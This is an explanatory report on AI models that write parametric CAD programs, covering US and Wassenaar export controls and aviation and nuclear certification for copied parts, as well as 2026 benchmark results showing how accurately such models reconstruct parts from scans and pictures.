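# AI models that generate CAD: misuse for copying regulated engineering parts, and where safeguards belong

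## What CAD-generating models are, and what has been claimed about their risks

Computer-aided design (CAD) is the use of software to make precise digital models of physical objects. Engineers design most manufactured parts this way, and workshops make the parts from the resulting files. Since about 2021, researchers have trained AI models to produce CAD designs. By 2026, general-purpose AI models and small specialised ones could turn a picture, a scan or a written description of a part into an editable CAD program, though often with mistakes.

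This ability is relevant to reverse engineering, which means working out a part's design from the part itself, or from images or scans of it, in order to reproduce or change it. Much reverse engineering is routine. For example, a factory may need to replace a broken part whose drawings no longer exist. But governments restrict some parts for security reasons, and require approval before anyone installs certain others, such as aircraft parts. Researchers who build and test CAD-generating models have said that these models could speed up the copying of such parts, but mostly in short ethics statements at the end of their papers.

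### Meshes, boundary representations and parametric programs

A simple way to store a part's shape is a mesh, a list of points joined into triangles that cover the surface. A mesh can only approximate curved surfaces. For example, if a flat steel plate has a round hole 22 mm across and the mesh has 24 straight segments around the hole's rim, the middle of each segment lies about 0.09 mm inside the true circle. More triangles narrow that gap but never close it. The mesh also doesn't record the hole as a feature, so anyone who wants to widen it has to move the points. A 3D scan often starts as a point cloud, which contains even less information because it lists surface points without joining them.

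A boundary representation, or B-rep, stores the same plate as seven faces, six flat and one cylindrical, together with the edges and corners where they meet. Each face has an exact mathematical description, so the hole's diameter can be read directly from the file. The *Introduction* to build123d, another open-source CAD library, lists this precision as an advantage over meshes. Engineers usually exchange B-reps as STEP files, while the STL files common in 3D printing hold meshes. A B-rep describes the finished shape, but it need not include the order in which the designer built the part or the rule that the hole should stay central if the plate is enlarged.

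A parametric CAD program is a script or operation history that builds a solid from named dimensions, so changing a number changes the part. In *Improving CAD design with LLMs*, the AI institute Mila compares it to a recipe whose steps turn flat sketches into solid features. In commercial packages such as SolidWorks and CATIA, and in the open-source FreeCAD, the recipe is a history of features that the user edits on screen. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) explain in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* that a change to an early step carries through to everything that depends on it.

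CadQuery, an open-source Python library, does the same job in plain text. Its developers want scripts to stay close to how one person would describe an object to another, according to CadQuery's *Introduction*. The script below is a shortened variant of the quick-start example from CadQuery, with dimensions in millimetres:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length = 80.0
width = 60.0
thickness = 10.0
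hole_diameter = 22.0

plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z")
    .workplane()
    .hole(hole_diameter)
)

cq.exporters.export(plate, "plate.step")
```

Changing 22.0 to 30.0 and rerunning the script produces a new file describing a plate with a 30 mm hole, without any redrawing. Changing 80.0 to 100.0 in the same way makes the plate longer and keeps the hole in the centre.

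### From a picture to a solid

A CAD-generating model takes a description of a part and produces a program of this kind. The description can be text, which is convenient but usually incomplete, since many parts fit the words "a bracket with two holes". For that reason, *CADBENCH* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on images and meshes, which have a true shape to compare the answer with. The images included single grey renderings, four views combined in one picture, and photorealistic scenes with varied lighting and backgrounds. Other systems start from point clouds or from engineering drawings marked with dimensions.

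Models can also take existing code as input. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that generate code from visual material, distinguishes direct generation from editing, where the model changes a design on instruction, and from refinement, where it repairs a flawed draft until the draft fits a reference. Editing is closer to ordinary engineering work. According to the blog post that introduced BenchCAD (2026), a widely used test, engineers rarely write a part from scratch and instead open an existing program and change a few lines.

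Some CAD-generating models are general-purpose systems, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, that can write CadQuery code. Others are specialised and much smaller, at around two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of these, CAD-Recode, converts point clouds into CadQuery scripts. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers fine-tuned it on a million scripts. In this field, "reverse engineering" is an ordinary technical term that implies nothing illicit, as in the subtitle of the 2025 paper on CAD-Recode, "Reverse engineering CAD code from point clouds".

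A generated program is only text until a geometry kernel, the software that represents solids and calculates with them, executes it. CadQuery uses the open-source kernel Open CASCADE Technology, as does FreeCAD. When the plate script runs, the `box` line makes the kernel create a block with six faces. The next two lines select the top face and place a working plane on it. The `hole` line makes the kernel subtract a cylinder from the block, compute the two circles where the cylinder meets the top and bottom, and return a solid with seven faces. The last line writes that solid to a STEP file, which most other CAD programs can open.

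The order of the steps in a CAD program matters. Zhang and colleagues asked four leading models to widen the central bore of a motor end cap, a flange with a raised boss on top. Three of them placed the cut before the line that adds the boss. Their programs ran without error, but the kernel cut the flange and then covered the hole with the solid boss.

Running without error is a minimal requirement, though many generated programs fail it. To build their own collection of CadQuery programs, Zhang and colleagues ran each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment. They discarded any that had invalid code, crashed, took longer than 30 seconds, or produced a solid that was inside out or had practically no volume. Doris and colleagues likewise count an answer as valid only if it runs and produces a proper solid. Since then, researchers have moved towards testing agents, which are models that can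 run their program, inspect the result and try again. Chen and colleagues, for example, have agents work inside FreeCAD and save a native FreeCAD document with its feature history intact.

### Benchmarks and deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Zhang and colleagues released BenchCAD, which is separate from CADBENCH, in May 2026. It contains 17,900 CadQuery programs from 106 part families. A part family is a class of parts, such as coil springs or pipe flanges, built by one parametric recipe. Models have to generate a program from four views of a part, edit a program according to a written instruction, and answer numerical questions about parts from pictures or code.

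The main measure for generated programs is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume two solids share divided by the volume they cover together. Identical shapes score 1. The plate with the 22 mm hole and the plate with the 30 mm hole have an IoU of about 0.93, even though a bolt that fits the smaller hole would be loose in the larger one.

Benchmark authors decide which parts to include, how to document them and how much to publish. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a benchmark of 81 mechanical parts and tasks, described in *CADGenBench (Inputs)*. It publishes the inputs and keeps the correct answers in a private repository. Zhang and colleagues published their programs in full, under a licence that allows any reuse with attribution, and present the collection as both a training resource and a test. BenchCAD 2.0 followed on 12 October 2026, and Chen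 and colleagues list reverse engineering from rendered views among its additions. Zhang and colleagues call these choices about tasks and data the benchmark layer.

Deploying a model means giving people access to it, typically through a website, an app or a programming interface. At this deployment layer, the provider can set rules of use, filter requests and answers, and check who holds an account. One trained model can have several deployments. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as configurations of a single new model in their system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks). The card also has a section on results from BenchCAD, a benchmark whose maintainers advertise that leading AI companies cite it in such reports. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or retrain it without the developer, so no single provider controls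 access to it.

### Early warnings about text-to-CAD

Warnings about AI-generated shapes predate the models that generate CAD programs well. OpenAI's *Point-E* (2022) presented a system that turned text prompts into coloured point clouds. The paper warned that people might use the system to create blueprints for dangerous objects, or might trust a blueprint as safe although nobody had tested it. Its example was a 3D-printable gear, three inches across and half an inch thick, which could break in service even though the user meant no harm. The system was a weak tool for making either kind of blueprint. *Point-E* acknowledged that the output was fairly coarse and that converting it to a mesh could lose parts of the shape.

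In 2023 the designer Reggie Raye and the neuroscientist K. Alexandria Bond wrote a full essay on the subject, *Text-to-CAD*, for The Gradient. They listed the "mass creation of weapons" first among the severe downsides, alongside racist or otherwise objectionable material. They also expected a flood of poor 3D models in online repositories, breaches of designers' copyright, and the crowding out of non-western design traditions.

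Raye and Bond proposed better training data, a catalogue of proven design solutions that models could draw on, and filtering. They wanted curated data because they considered most public 3D models junk, and they called for shared benchmarks so that developers could measure progress. Only the filtering was a security measure. They said providers should detect and refuse prompts that ask for weapons and other objectionable content, but conceded that once someone open-sources or leaks a model, it will fulfil many of the requests that a provider would have refused.

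In their essay, Raye and Bond named four systems, including Point-E, but none of them generated parametric programs. They had to imagine one that did, in a scene where a designer asks for the parameters of a laptop concept and receives a list of twenty. The designer has the missing hinge type added, then widens the new hinge by raising its width parameter. Raye and Bond discussed copying existing products only as a matter of copyright, and did not mention copying parts that are regulated for security or safety.

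### The four claims in BenchCAD's ethics statement

Zhang and colleagues name that risk in the last appendix of their paper, on ethics and broader impact. Its four sentences contain four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

1. The dataset holds nothing sensitive. Zhang and colleagues write that it has no personal data, no proprietary designs and "no safety-sensitive specifications", and they repeat the last phrase in the dataset's documentation. Elsewhere in the paper they describe where the parts come from. A script generates each one from a recipe that experts wrote for its family, and no part comes from a company's files. For 52 of the 106 families the dimensions follow published industrial standards, which the dataset cites by number without reproducing their text.

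2. Faster copying of regulated parts is a risk of capable models in general. The exact wording is "accelerated reverse-engineering of regulated components", which they give as one example of the potential risks of CAD-capable models and describe as "not specific to BenchCAD". They do not deny that the risk exists. They deny that it belongs to their benchmark in particular.

3. The people who deploy models are better placed to deal with this risk than the people who write benchmarks. In the original, such risks are "best addressed at the model-deployment layer rather than the benchmark layer". The comparison is between those two places only. Zhang and colleagues do not mention anyone who controls design files, manufacturing machines or the installation of parts.

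4. The work adds no harm beyond what open-source CAD already makes possible. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It is also narrower than it may look at first, because it covers the negative impact "specific to this work", meaning the benchmark. A reader could accept it and still think that the models add a good deal.

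The appendix gives no argument for any of this. It does not estimate how much time a model might save someone copying a part, give an example of a safeguard that a provider could apply, or describe what open-source CAD tools already allow. Such brevity is common. *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate FreeCAD, has a similarly short ethics statement that also leaves safeguards to "future deployments", which should include review by qualified engineers and checks before anyone uses a generated part.

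Zhang and colleagues also do not explain what would make a specification "safety-sensitive" or which components count as "regulated", although these are two of their most important terms. "Regulated" could mean a part whose drawings require a government licence to send abroad, or a part that anyone may copy but that needs approval before it can be fitted to an aircraft.

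## Which engineering parts are regulated, and for what reason

Governments put export controls on parts that would help a foreign army or an armed group, and require safety certification for parts that could injure people if they failed in normal use. Emailing a drawing of an export-controlled part to someone abroad can be an offence even if nobody makes the part. The owner of a safety-certified part can usually measure and draw it freely, and needs approval only to produce copies for use.

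### Export-controlled parts

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department, cover the weapons, military equipment and parts on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the other set, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most goods that the State Department does not exclusively control. The EAR's Commerce Control List includes dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, and some less sensitive military items.

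Both sets of rules cover design information as well as objects. The ITAR term for this information is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), includes information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, such as blueprints, drawings and photographs. The EAR term is "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security lists computer-aided design files as one form it can take, along with "information revealed through visual inspection".

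If an engineer reverse-engineers a controlled part by measuring it and writing down its dimensions, the notes can need a licence just as the manufacturer's drawing does. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by export-control specialists, argues that both definitions depend on the content of the information, regardless of whether a human engineer, a photocopier or an AI model produced it. It is less settled who counts as the exporter when a model produces the information.

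An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved certain firearm silencers from the Munitions List to the Commerce list, effective 20 November. Exporters need authorisation to release the related technology to foreign persons, whether abroad or in the United States. The rule does not limit who may acquire silencers inside the country. An American who copies a controlled part in a home workshop and doesn't show it to a foreigner has therefore not exported anything, although companies in the business of making defence articles must register with the State Department.

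Many other countries base their rules on lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes the group's definition of technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". That definition alone would cover almost any engineering drawing. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) narrows the controls to technology that is "required" for a listed item. That technology stays controlled even when someone uses it for an unlisted item.

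The Bureau of Industry and Security explains "required" with a hypothetical product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production methods together achieve 399 MHz, and two further methods raise the speed to at least 400 MHz. Only those two are required technology, because they achieve the controlled performance. The test is much broader for military items that have no performance threshold. For a listed military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making it "for military use" is required, however minor.

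### Why the shape of a part rarely settles its status

Many export-controlled parts are not listed by name. They are controlled because a list entry covers every part "specially designed" for some larger item, such as a military aircraft. The two sets of US export rules define this phrase in nearly the same way. Both definitions first include almost everything, then exclude many parts.

Suppose the plate from the CadQuery script, 80 mm by 60 mm with a 22 mm hole, holds a pump in a military aircraft. It initially counts as specially designed simply because it is a part for use in that aircraft. It no longer counts if a plate with the same function and performance, and an equivalent shape and fit, is or was in production for an ordinary commercial machine. It also no longer counts if its developers knew that it would go into both military and ordinary products, or had no particular product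 in mind, but the exporter can use either of these last two grounds only if documents from the time of development support it.

The eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* excludes some small parts from that term, including fasteners, washers, bushings and springs, regardless of their form or fit. Coil springs, one of BenchCAD's part families, are therefore outside any ITAR entry that depends on the term "specially designed". The EAR contain the same exclusion.

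Whether a part is regulated can depend on its material as much as its history. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 list includes gaskets specially designed for aircraft or aerospace use if certain fluorinated compounds make up more than half their weight. The entry does not cover a gasket of the same shape made of ordinary rubber. Someone with only a CAD file of the shape could not tell the two apart.

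Under the EAR, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for that new item. So if someone widens the hole in a controlled plate by changing one number in a script, the new plate needs its own classification. It may well have the same status as the old one, but the exporter cannot assume so.

### When publication lifts the restriction

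Controlling information that anyone can find in a library would achieve little, and both sets of US rules exempt published information. But they define publication differently, as Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* shows. The ITAR definition lists particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, patent offices and open conferences in the United States. Release in any other form counts only after the responsible government department has approved it. Under the EAR, it is enough to post unclassified information on a public website without restrictions on sharing it.

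As a result, the legal effect of posting a drawing online depends on which list the part is on. Suppose a company puts a part's full drawings on its website without consulting anyone. If the part is on the Commerce list, the drawings are published and, with few exceptions, outside the EAR. If it is on the Munitions List, the upload alone does not put the drawings in the public domain, and the company may have made an unauthorised export. ITAR also exempts engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and basic marketing descriptions of what a product does, but neither exemption would normally cover a dimensioned drawing.

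One of the few exceptions on the EAR side concerns files for making guns. Paragraph (c) of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current as of 13 August 2026, applies to software or technology posted online that is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. The file must be in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code" and ready to go into a machine that will make the object. AMF is a 3D printing format, and G-code is a list of movements for a machine tool or printer. A file that meets these conditions stays under export control even though anyone can download it.

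The provision dates from January 2020, when the two departments issued rules moving many firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. A court injunction kept 3D-printing files for guns under ITAR for another year. According to the Federal Register (2021), the transfer took full effect on 26 May 2021, after an appeals court overturned the injunction. Commerce last amended the section in April 2024. The Federal Register's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) reversed licence requirements from 2024 but did not amend the part of the regulations that contains paragraph (c). The 2026 rule on silencers did not amend it either.

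This exception covers only guns, so it has no effect on a published design for a pump or a turbine part. Its wording also fits the last stage of digital manufacturing better than the earlier ones. With a parametric CAD program, someone still has to run it, export the shape and prepare instructions for a particular printer or machine tool. The section does not define how much of this work can remain before a file falls outside it.

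### Safety-certified parts

For safety-certified parts, governments regulate the finished part, while the drawings are mostly a commercial matter. Civil aviation has the most developed system for regulating copies. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and airlines want cheaper alternatives to the original manufacturer's parts. In the United States, a company generally needs a Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell its own version of a replacement part.

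US aviation rules forbid anyone to produce a replacement part that they know, or should know, is likely to end up on a certified aircraft, unless one of several exceptions applies. These include parts made under a Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA) and standard parts, such as nuts and bolts, made to a government or industry specification. Owners and operators may also produce parts to maintain their own aircraft, but the parts must still meet airworthiness requirements.

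An applicant for a PMA names the aircraft, engine or propeller on which the part will go, then submits the design, which consists of drawings, specifications, and the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that determine the part's strength. The applicant must then show, in one of two ways, that the design meets the airworthiness requirements for that product.

The first is to show that the design is identical to one the FAA has already approved as part of the aircraft. Usually the applicant has a licence from the original manufacturer and works from the original drawings. An applicant can in principle show identity without a licence, but the FAA warns in its guidance that reverse engineering alone will rarely be enough. Someone with only finished parts can copy their dimensions and material, but can hardly prove that the tolerances and manufacturing processes match the original's.

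So companies that copy from samples generally take the second way, known as test and computation. If the plate with the 22 mm hole held equipment in an airliner, the applicant might buy several new plates from the original manufacturer and measure them all. A laboratory would identify the alloy and its heat treatment. The applicant would use these results to draw up its own design and tolerances. Then it would calculate the stresses around the hole under flight and landing loads, and perhaps load its plates and the originals until they broke. The comparison has to show that the copy is at least as good as the approved part. Alternatively, the applicant can show directly that its plate meets the requirements, without comparing it to the original. The amount of evidence required depends on what would happen if the part failed, so a turbine disc needs far more than a cabin bracket.

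Besides getting the design approved, the applicant must have a quality system to ensure that every part it produces matches that design, and must mark its parts so that mechanics can trace them. After approval, it must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. Even an accurate CAD model supplies only some of the drawings in the application and very little else that the FAA requires.

Nuclear power has a similar procedure, called commercial-grade dedication. US plants often need safety-related parts whose original suppliers have left the nuclear business. The procedure lets the plant or a specialist company establish that an ordinary industrial part is fit for a safety function. Engineers identify the characteristics that the function depends on, such as a relay's response time or a valve stem's hardness, and verify them by inspection, testing, analysis or supervision of the manufacturer.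 The part then counts as equivalent to one made under a full nuclear quality programme. As in aviation, a matching shape is only some of the evidence needed to show how the part will perform.

Some parts are subject to both export controls and safety regulation. Reactor pressure vessels, primary coolant pumps and control rods fall under nuclear export rules, and many ordinary airliner parts are on the Commerce list, though usually with light controls. Someone copying these parts may need an export licence for the drawings and separate approval for the copy.

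### When copying is lawful, and why people do it

Whether someone may copy another company's product depends mainly on patent, trade-secret and contract law, not on either set of rules. These three areas of law protect the original manufacturer's business rather than the public.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. Working out how a patented pump functions is generally lawful, since the patent has to explain the invention. Until the patent expires, making the pump without permission is infringement, even for someone who arrived at the design independently. People who buy a patented product may repair it. In *Aro Manufacturing v. Convertible Top Replacement* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that car owners could replace the worn fabric of a patented convertible roof, because the patent covered the whole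 roof assembly and not the fabric by itself. Making a replacement part that has its own patent would require permission.

Trade-secret law protects information that a company keeps confidential, such as the temperature of a heat treatment, but only against people who obtain it improperly. It allows someone to buy a product and take it apart to learn the secret. The US Supreme Court recognized this in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, also permit reverse engineering. Stealing a part's drawing, or bribing an employee for it, is unlawful even if the thief could have measured the part instead.

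In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned copying a boat hull by making a mould directly from someone else's finished boat. The court held that the law gave unpatented designs a protection that Congress had reserved for patented ones. Copying an unpatented bracket by scanning it is lawful in the United States for much the same reason, though separate design rights may protect a product's appearance.

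A contract can take away the freedom to reverse engineer a part. A customer who borrows a part may promise not to measure it, and software licences often forbid reverse engineering. A US appeals court enforced such a licence in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a dispute over add-on software for a CAD package. In Europe, the trade secrets directive protects reverse engineering only by people who have no valid duty not to acquire the information. Such a promise binds the person who made it, so it usually doesn't affect someone who buys the same part elsewhere.

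Much copying within these limits keeps old equipment running, such as factory presses and museum locomotives whose manufacturers have closed. A customer may also copy a part because the original supplier still exists but takes a year to deliver or charges too much.

Armed forces also have parts copied, and these parts are often export-controlled. Since the 1980s US law has required the Defense Department to give American companies the chance to buy or borrow replacement parts so that they can copy or modify the designs and bid to supply the parts. The department wants competition for items that only one company makes. A company borrows a sample, measures it, has the material analysed and prepares its own drawings. It then sends the drawings to the military engineers responsible for the equipment, who decide whether to accept the company as a supplier. The department can withhold parts for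 security reasons. Companies that want its export-controlled drawings must first enrol in a joint US–Canadian certification programme.

A tool that made this work faster would save the government money, but it would also accelerate the reverse engineering of regulated components, in the sense meant by BenchCAD's ethics statement. Whether that does harm depends on who receives the design and what happens to the copies.

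### Two different harms

The first possible harm is that a country or armed group acquires a part that export controls were meant to deny it, or the ability to make that part. Those responsible would be anyone who passes on the design without permission, such as a careless exporter, a smuggler or a dishonest employee, and the foreign manufacturer or government that uses it. The same drawing might lawfully go to an ally's repair depot, so the recipient matters as much as the part. SIPRI explains that governments therefore have catch-all controls on unlisted technology. These can require a licence when the technology is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

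The second reason is to prevent the use of unsafe copies. The recipient may be an airline, a hospital or a power station that intends no harm. A manufacturer skips the tests, a dealer sells the part with false papers, or a mechanic fits it without checking where it came from. Some of these people are committing fraud, while others trust the part because it looks right. The design file alone injures nobody, and careful inspectors can still remove the part after it is made.

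A more accurate copy generally makes the first harm worse, since the buyer wants a part that works. With unsafe copies, accuracy can reduce the danger or add to it. A plate with correct dimensions is less likely to fail because of a bad fit, but a mechanic is also less likely to notice if it is made of the wrong alloy.

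## How models reconstruct a part as an editable program, and how accurately

To copy a steel plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick, with a 10 mm hole in the middle for a locating pin, a machinist could measure it with callipers and write the CadQuery script by hand. Copying a pump housing or a gear takes the same steps but much more skill, and AI models can now perform several of those steps. In tests published in 2026, models usually got the overall shape roughly right but often made mistakes in the details and dimensions that determine whether a part fits.

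### From the physical part to a working program

Someone first has to capture the part's shape as data, which no CAD-generating model does. Callipers are enough for a plate, but an engineer would normally use a 3D scanner for a curved part. Neither 3D scanners nor cameras can record internal passages, so copying a valve body may require cutting a sample in half or X-ray scanning it.

Photographs are easier to obtain than scans, but a photograph alone doesn't show a part's size. Neither do the pictures in BenchCAD, where every part is scaled so that its longest side is 1. A model that reproduced such a part perfectly would recover only its proportions, and someone would still have to measure at least one length on the original. Fine dimensions are also hard to read from a picture. If the 100 mm plate fills 2,000 pixels of a photograph, each pixel covers 0.05 mm, more than three times the error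 that a close-fitting pin hole allows.

The next step is to align the views. Scanning software does this by matching the areas where scans overlap. With pictures, the model has to match edges across views and work out which way the part faces. BenchCAD reports that GPT-5.3 captured several small features of a bearing retainer cap but extruded the body in the wrong direction.

They also scored 164 of GPT-4o's answers twice, first as given and then after trying all 24 right-angle orientations of the solid. Rotation raised the IoU by 0.05 on average for parts built up from a horizontal plane and by more than 0.2 for parts built out from a vertical plane, so many of the answers in the second group had roughly the right shape but the wrong orientation. A benchmark with a fixed orientation penalizes this heavily, but someone copying the part can rotate the finished solid.

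Engineers call the holes, slots, pockets and rounded edges of a part its features. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra six exact B-reps and asked it to identify the features a machinist would have to cut. It got three of the parts completely right. On the complex parts, its mistakes included treating two separate holes as one feature and mistaking the outside of a cylinder for a hole. It did better at classifying whole parts. In another test, it chose the correct class from a list of ten for all twelve parts.

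The model must then choose operations that produce those features. For the plate, it only needs to extrude a sketch, or pull a flat outline straight into a solid. Other shapes need a sweep, which moves an outline along a curved path, or a loft, which blends one outline into another. One model in the BenchCAD tests was shown a twisted bracket and wrote a program that never called CadQuery's twisting operation. The program produced two brackets at right angles with no twisted section between them.

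Models reproduce simple operations more often than complex ones. When the reference program used an extrusion, GPT-5.3 without extended reasoning also used one 83% of the time. It reproduced chamfers (bevelled edges) 9% of the time and none of the 25 fillets (rounded edges) in the same sample.

Each operation also needs dimensions, and engineers often choose them using knowledge that isn't visible in a picture. One of BenchCAD's coil springs follows the German standard DIN 2095, which calls for closed and ground ends. This means the last coils lie closer together and are ground flat so that the spring can stand upright. The model recognised a spring and correctly swept a wire along a helix. But it gave the wire the wrong cross-section and spaced the coils evenly from end to end, so the spring would rest on the tips of its wire.

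Another BenchCAD experiment suggests that pictures give models little help with numbers. Models received a program and had to change one feature. The best of them did well with a written instruction, but every model scored close to zero when it had only a picture of the desired result.

Writing the code is one of the easier steps. On BenchCAD, 94% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from pictures ran without error, although their shapes were often poor. Someone then has to run the program, compare the result with the original part and correct the program. An agent can do some of this alone by reading the CAD kernel's error messages, rendering the solid and revising the program.

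*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such a loop. A language model turns a written request into a list of features with their dimensions and constraints, then plans the order in which to build them. A CAD kernel carries out the plan, and the system checks the resulting solid against the list and sends any failures back for repair. In results from September 2026, 99.8% of the CAD models it produced were valid, and their IoU was 0.875. The loop can catch a wrong dimension because the written request states the right one. Someone who starts from a photograph would have to measure the part before they could make such a list.

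Zou and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra run, check and revise its work. The revisions fixed some defects, left others and occasionally made the geometry worse. The team concluded that a professional still has to verify the result.

### How CAD-Recode, cadrille and CADEvolve learned to write programs

Most specialised models that write CadQuery from scans follow the approach CAD-Recode established in December 2024. To train it, its developers needed many pairs of shapes and programs, but few real parts come with a program that anyone may use. So they generated a million synthetic scripts that draw sketches and extrude them. Running a script produces a shape, and sampling points from its surface produces something like a clean scan.

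CAD-Recode used supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples with known answers. It started from a small language model that had already learned a good deal of Python, so the model mainly had to learn how shapes correspond to code. In training, the model received a point cloud and predicted the matching script one token (a word or part of one) at a time. After each example, the training software adjusted the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

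This kind of training rewards a model for matching the text of a reference script, which doesn't guarantee the right shape. If the model writes 90.0 instead of 10.0 for the diameter of the hole in the plate, almost all of the script still matches the reference, but the part is useless. Another script might build the identical plate from different operations and match hardly any of the text. *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives this as a reason why models trained only by imitation often produce inconsistent or invalid geometry.

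The cadrille model, which accepts pictures and text as well as point clouds, therefore has a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes its own programs, a kernel runs them, and software measures the IoU between each result and the true shape. Training then makes high-scoring programs more likely. This stage requires the true shape but no reference script.

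The BenchCAD team trained a two-billion-parameter model in the same two stages, with large gains on their own test, and published the reward they used:

reward = 0.8 × IoU + 0.2 × (share of essential operations used)

For every prompt, the model wrote 16 programs and learned from the differences between their rewards. A program that Python cannot parse receives −1. A program with an IoU of 0.9 would receive 0.82 if it used half of the essential operations and 0.92 if it used all of them. The reward therefore somewhat favors using a sweep where an engineer would, even if stacked extrusions give nearly the same volume.

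Zhang, Li and Zhou added a reward for topology, the way a part's faces connect. Their software builds a graph of which faces touch and counts the changes needed to turn the generated part's graph into the true one. If a model leaves a 3 mm hole out of a large plate, the IoU barely changes, but its graph is missing a face.

CADEvolve (2026) mainly widened the training data. Its developers had a language model repeatedly rework a small set of hand-written CAD programs, producing about 1.3 million scripts. These include sweeps, lofts, fillets and shapes made by revolving an outline around an axis. According to the BenchCAD team, the scripts still lack helical sweeps, which springs and screw threads need, and proper construction of gear teeth.

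These models did very well on the field's older standard test, DeepCAD, a 2021 dataset of about 178,000 parts from the online CAD service Onshape. On its test set, cadrille reached an IoU of about 92%, and nearly all of its programs were valid.

DeepCAD is an easy test, though. All of its parts are made by sketching and extruding, the same operations used in CAD-Recode's training scripts. They average only 13 faces; the plate with one hole has seven. The parts with exact solid models in CADBENCH, the collection by Doris and colleagues, average 118 faces and resemble one another less. The point clouds in the DeepCAD test also usually come straight from the true CAD model, without the noise and gaps of a real scan.

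### Results on harder benchmarks

Several groups published harder tests in 2026, including BenchCAD and CADBENCH. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has 600 examples in which the model receives a description in words. *CADWorld* has 200 tasks that agents carry out in FreeCAD by viewing screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands.

| Benchmark | Task | Best published result |
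|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, May 2026 | Write a program from four views | Composite score of 0.318 or 0.397 for a general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| BenchCAD, May 2026 | Answer numerical questions about a part | 0.587 from pictures, 0.838 from code (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| BenchCAD, May 2026 | Edit a program on written instructions | 0.865 (GPT-5.3) |
| CADBENCH by Doris and colleagues, May 2026 | Write a program from a clean mesh | IoU 0.859 (CADFit) |
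| CADBENCH by Doris and colleagues, May 2026 | Write a program from one picture | IoU 0.412 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Text2CAD-Bench by Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Write a program from a description of a simple shape | IoU 0.62 (GPT-5.2) |
| *CADWorld*, 2026 | Complete a task in FreeCAD | 17.5% of tasks (GPT-5.4); a human expert completed 87.0% |

For the same model on its first task, BenchCAD reports a score of 0.318 in the main text and 0.397 in the full results table. Both scores are low. The table lists the model's IoU as 0.279. GPT-4o scored a composite 0.110 when it was given black images and had to guess. In the BenchCAD blog post, developer Haozhe Zhang reported that outlines were roughly right almost everywhere, but threads and fillets were missing.

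The specialised models had mixed results on the same task. CADEvolve reached an IoU of 0.75, far above any general-purpose model that reliably produced working programs, but it used only 37% of the essential operations and approximated many shapes by other means. That would be a problem for someone who wants to change the design later, though perhaps not for someone who only wants a copy. The IoU of cadrille fell to 0.07. The images may be partly responsible, since Doris and colleagues found that both models do poorly with images unlike those they were trained on.

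BenchCAD asked models the same questions twice, once with pictures of a part and once with its program. The questions included how many teeth a gear has and how the diameter at the root of its teeth compares with the diameter at their tips. Models scored 0.587 with pictures and 0.838 with the program, so they can evidently interpret a design once the numbers are written down, but lose much of the information when looking at the part. Even the picture score somewhat overstates how well they read images, because a model given a blank image scored 0.375 by guessing typical values.

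Editing scores are higher because the model starts from a correct program. The score measures how much of the gap between the old shape and the desired one the model closes:

score = (IoU of answer and target − IoU of original and target) ÷ (1 − IoU of original and target)

An instruction might ask a model to widen the hole in the first CadQuery script's 80 × 60 × 10 mm plate from 22 to 30 mm. The old and desired plates have an IoU of 0.926. A model that makes the hole 26 mm wide raises this to 0.959 and scores 0.44. A model that leaves the program unchanged scores 0, although its plain IoU is still 0.926.

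CADBENCH reports a similar gap between pictures and 3D data. The four specialised models that received clean meshes had IoUs between 0.67 and 0.86, while no model that worked from a single picture got above 0.41. A mesh contains the part's whole outer surface, including the back, which a single picture does not show. Whether someone copying a part uses a 3D scanner or a camera may therefore matter as much as which model they use.

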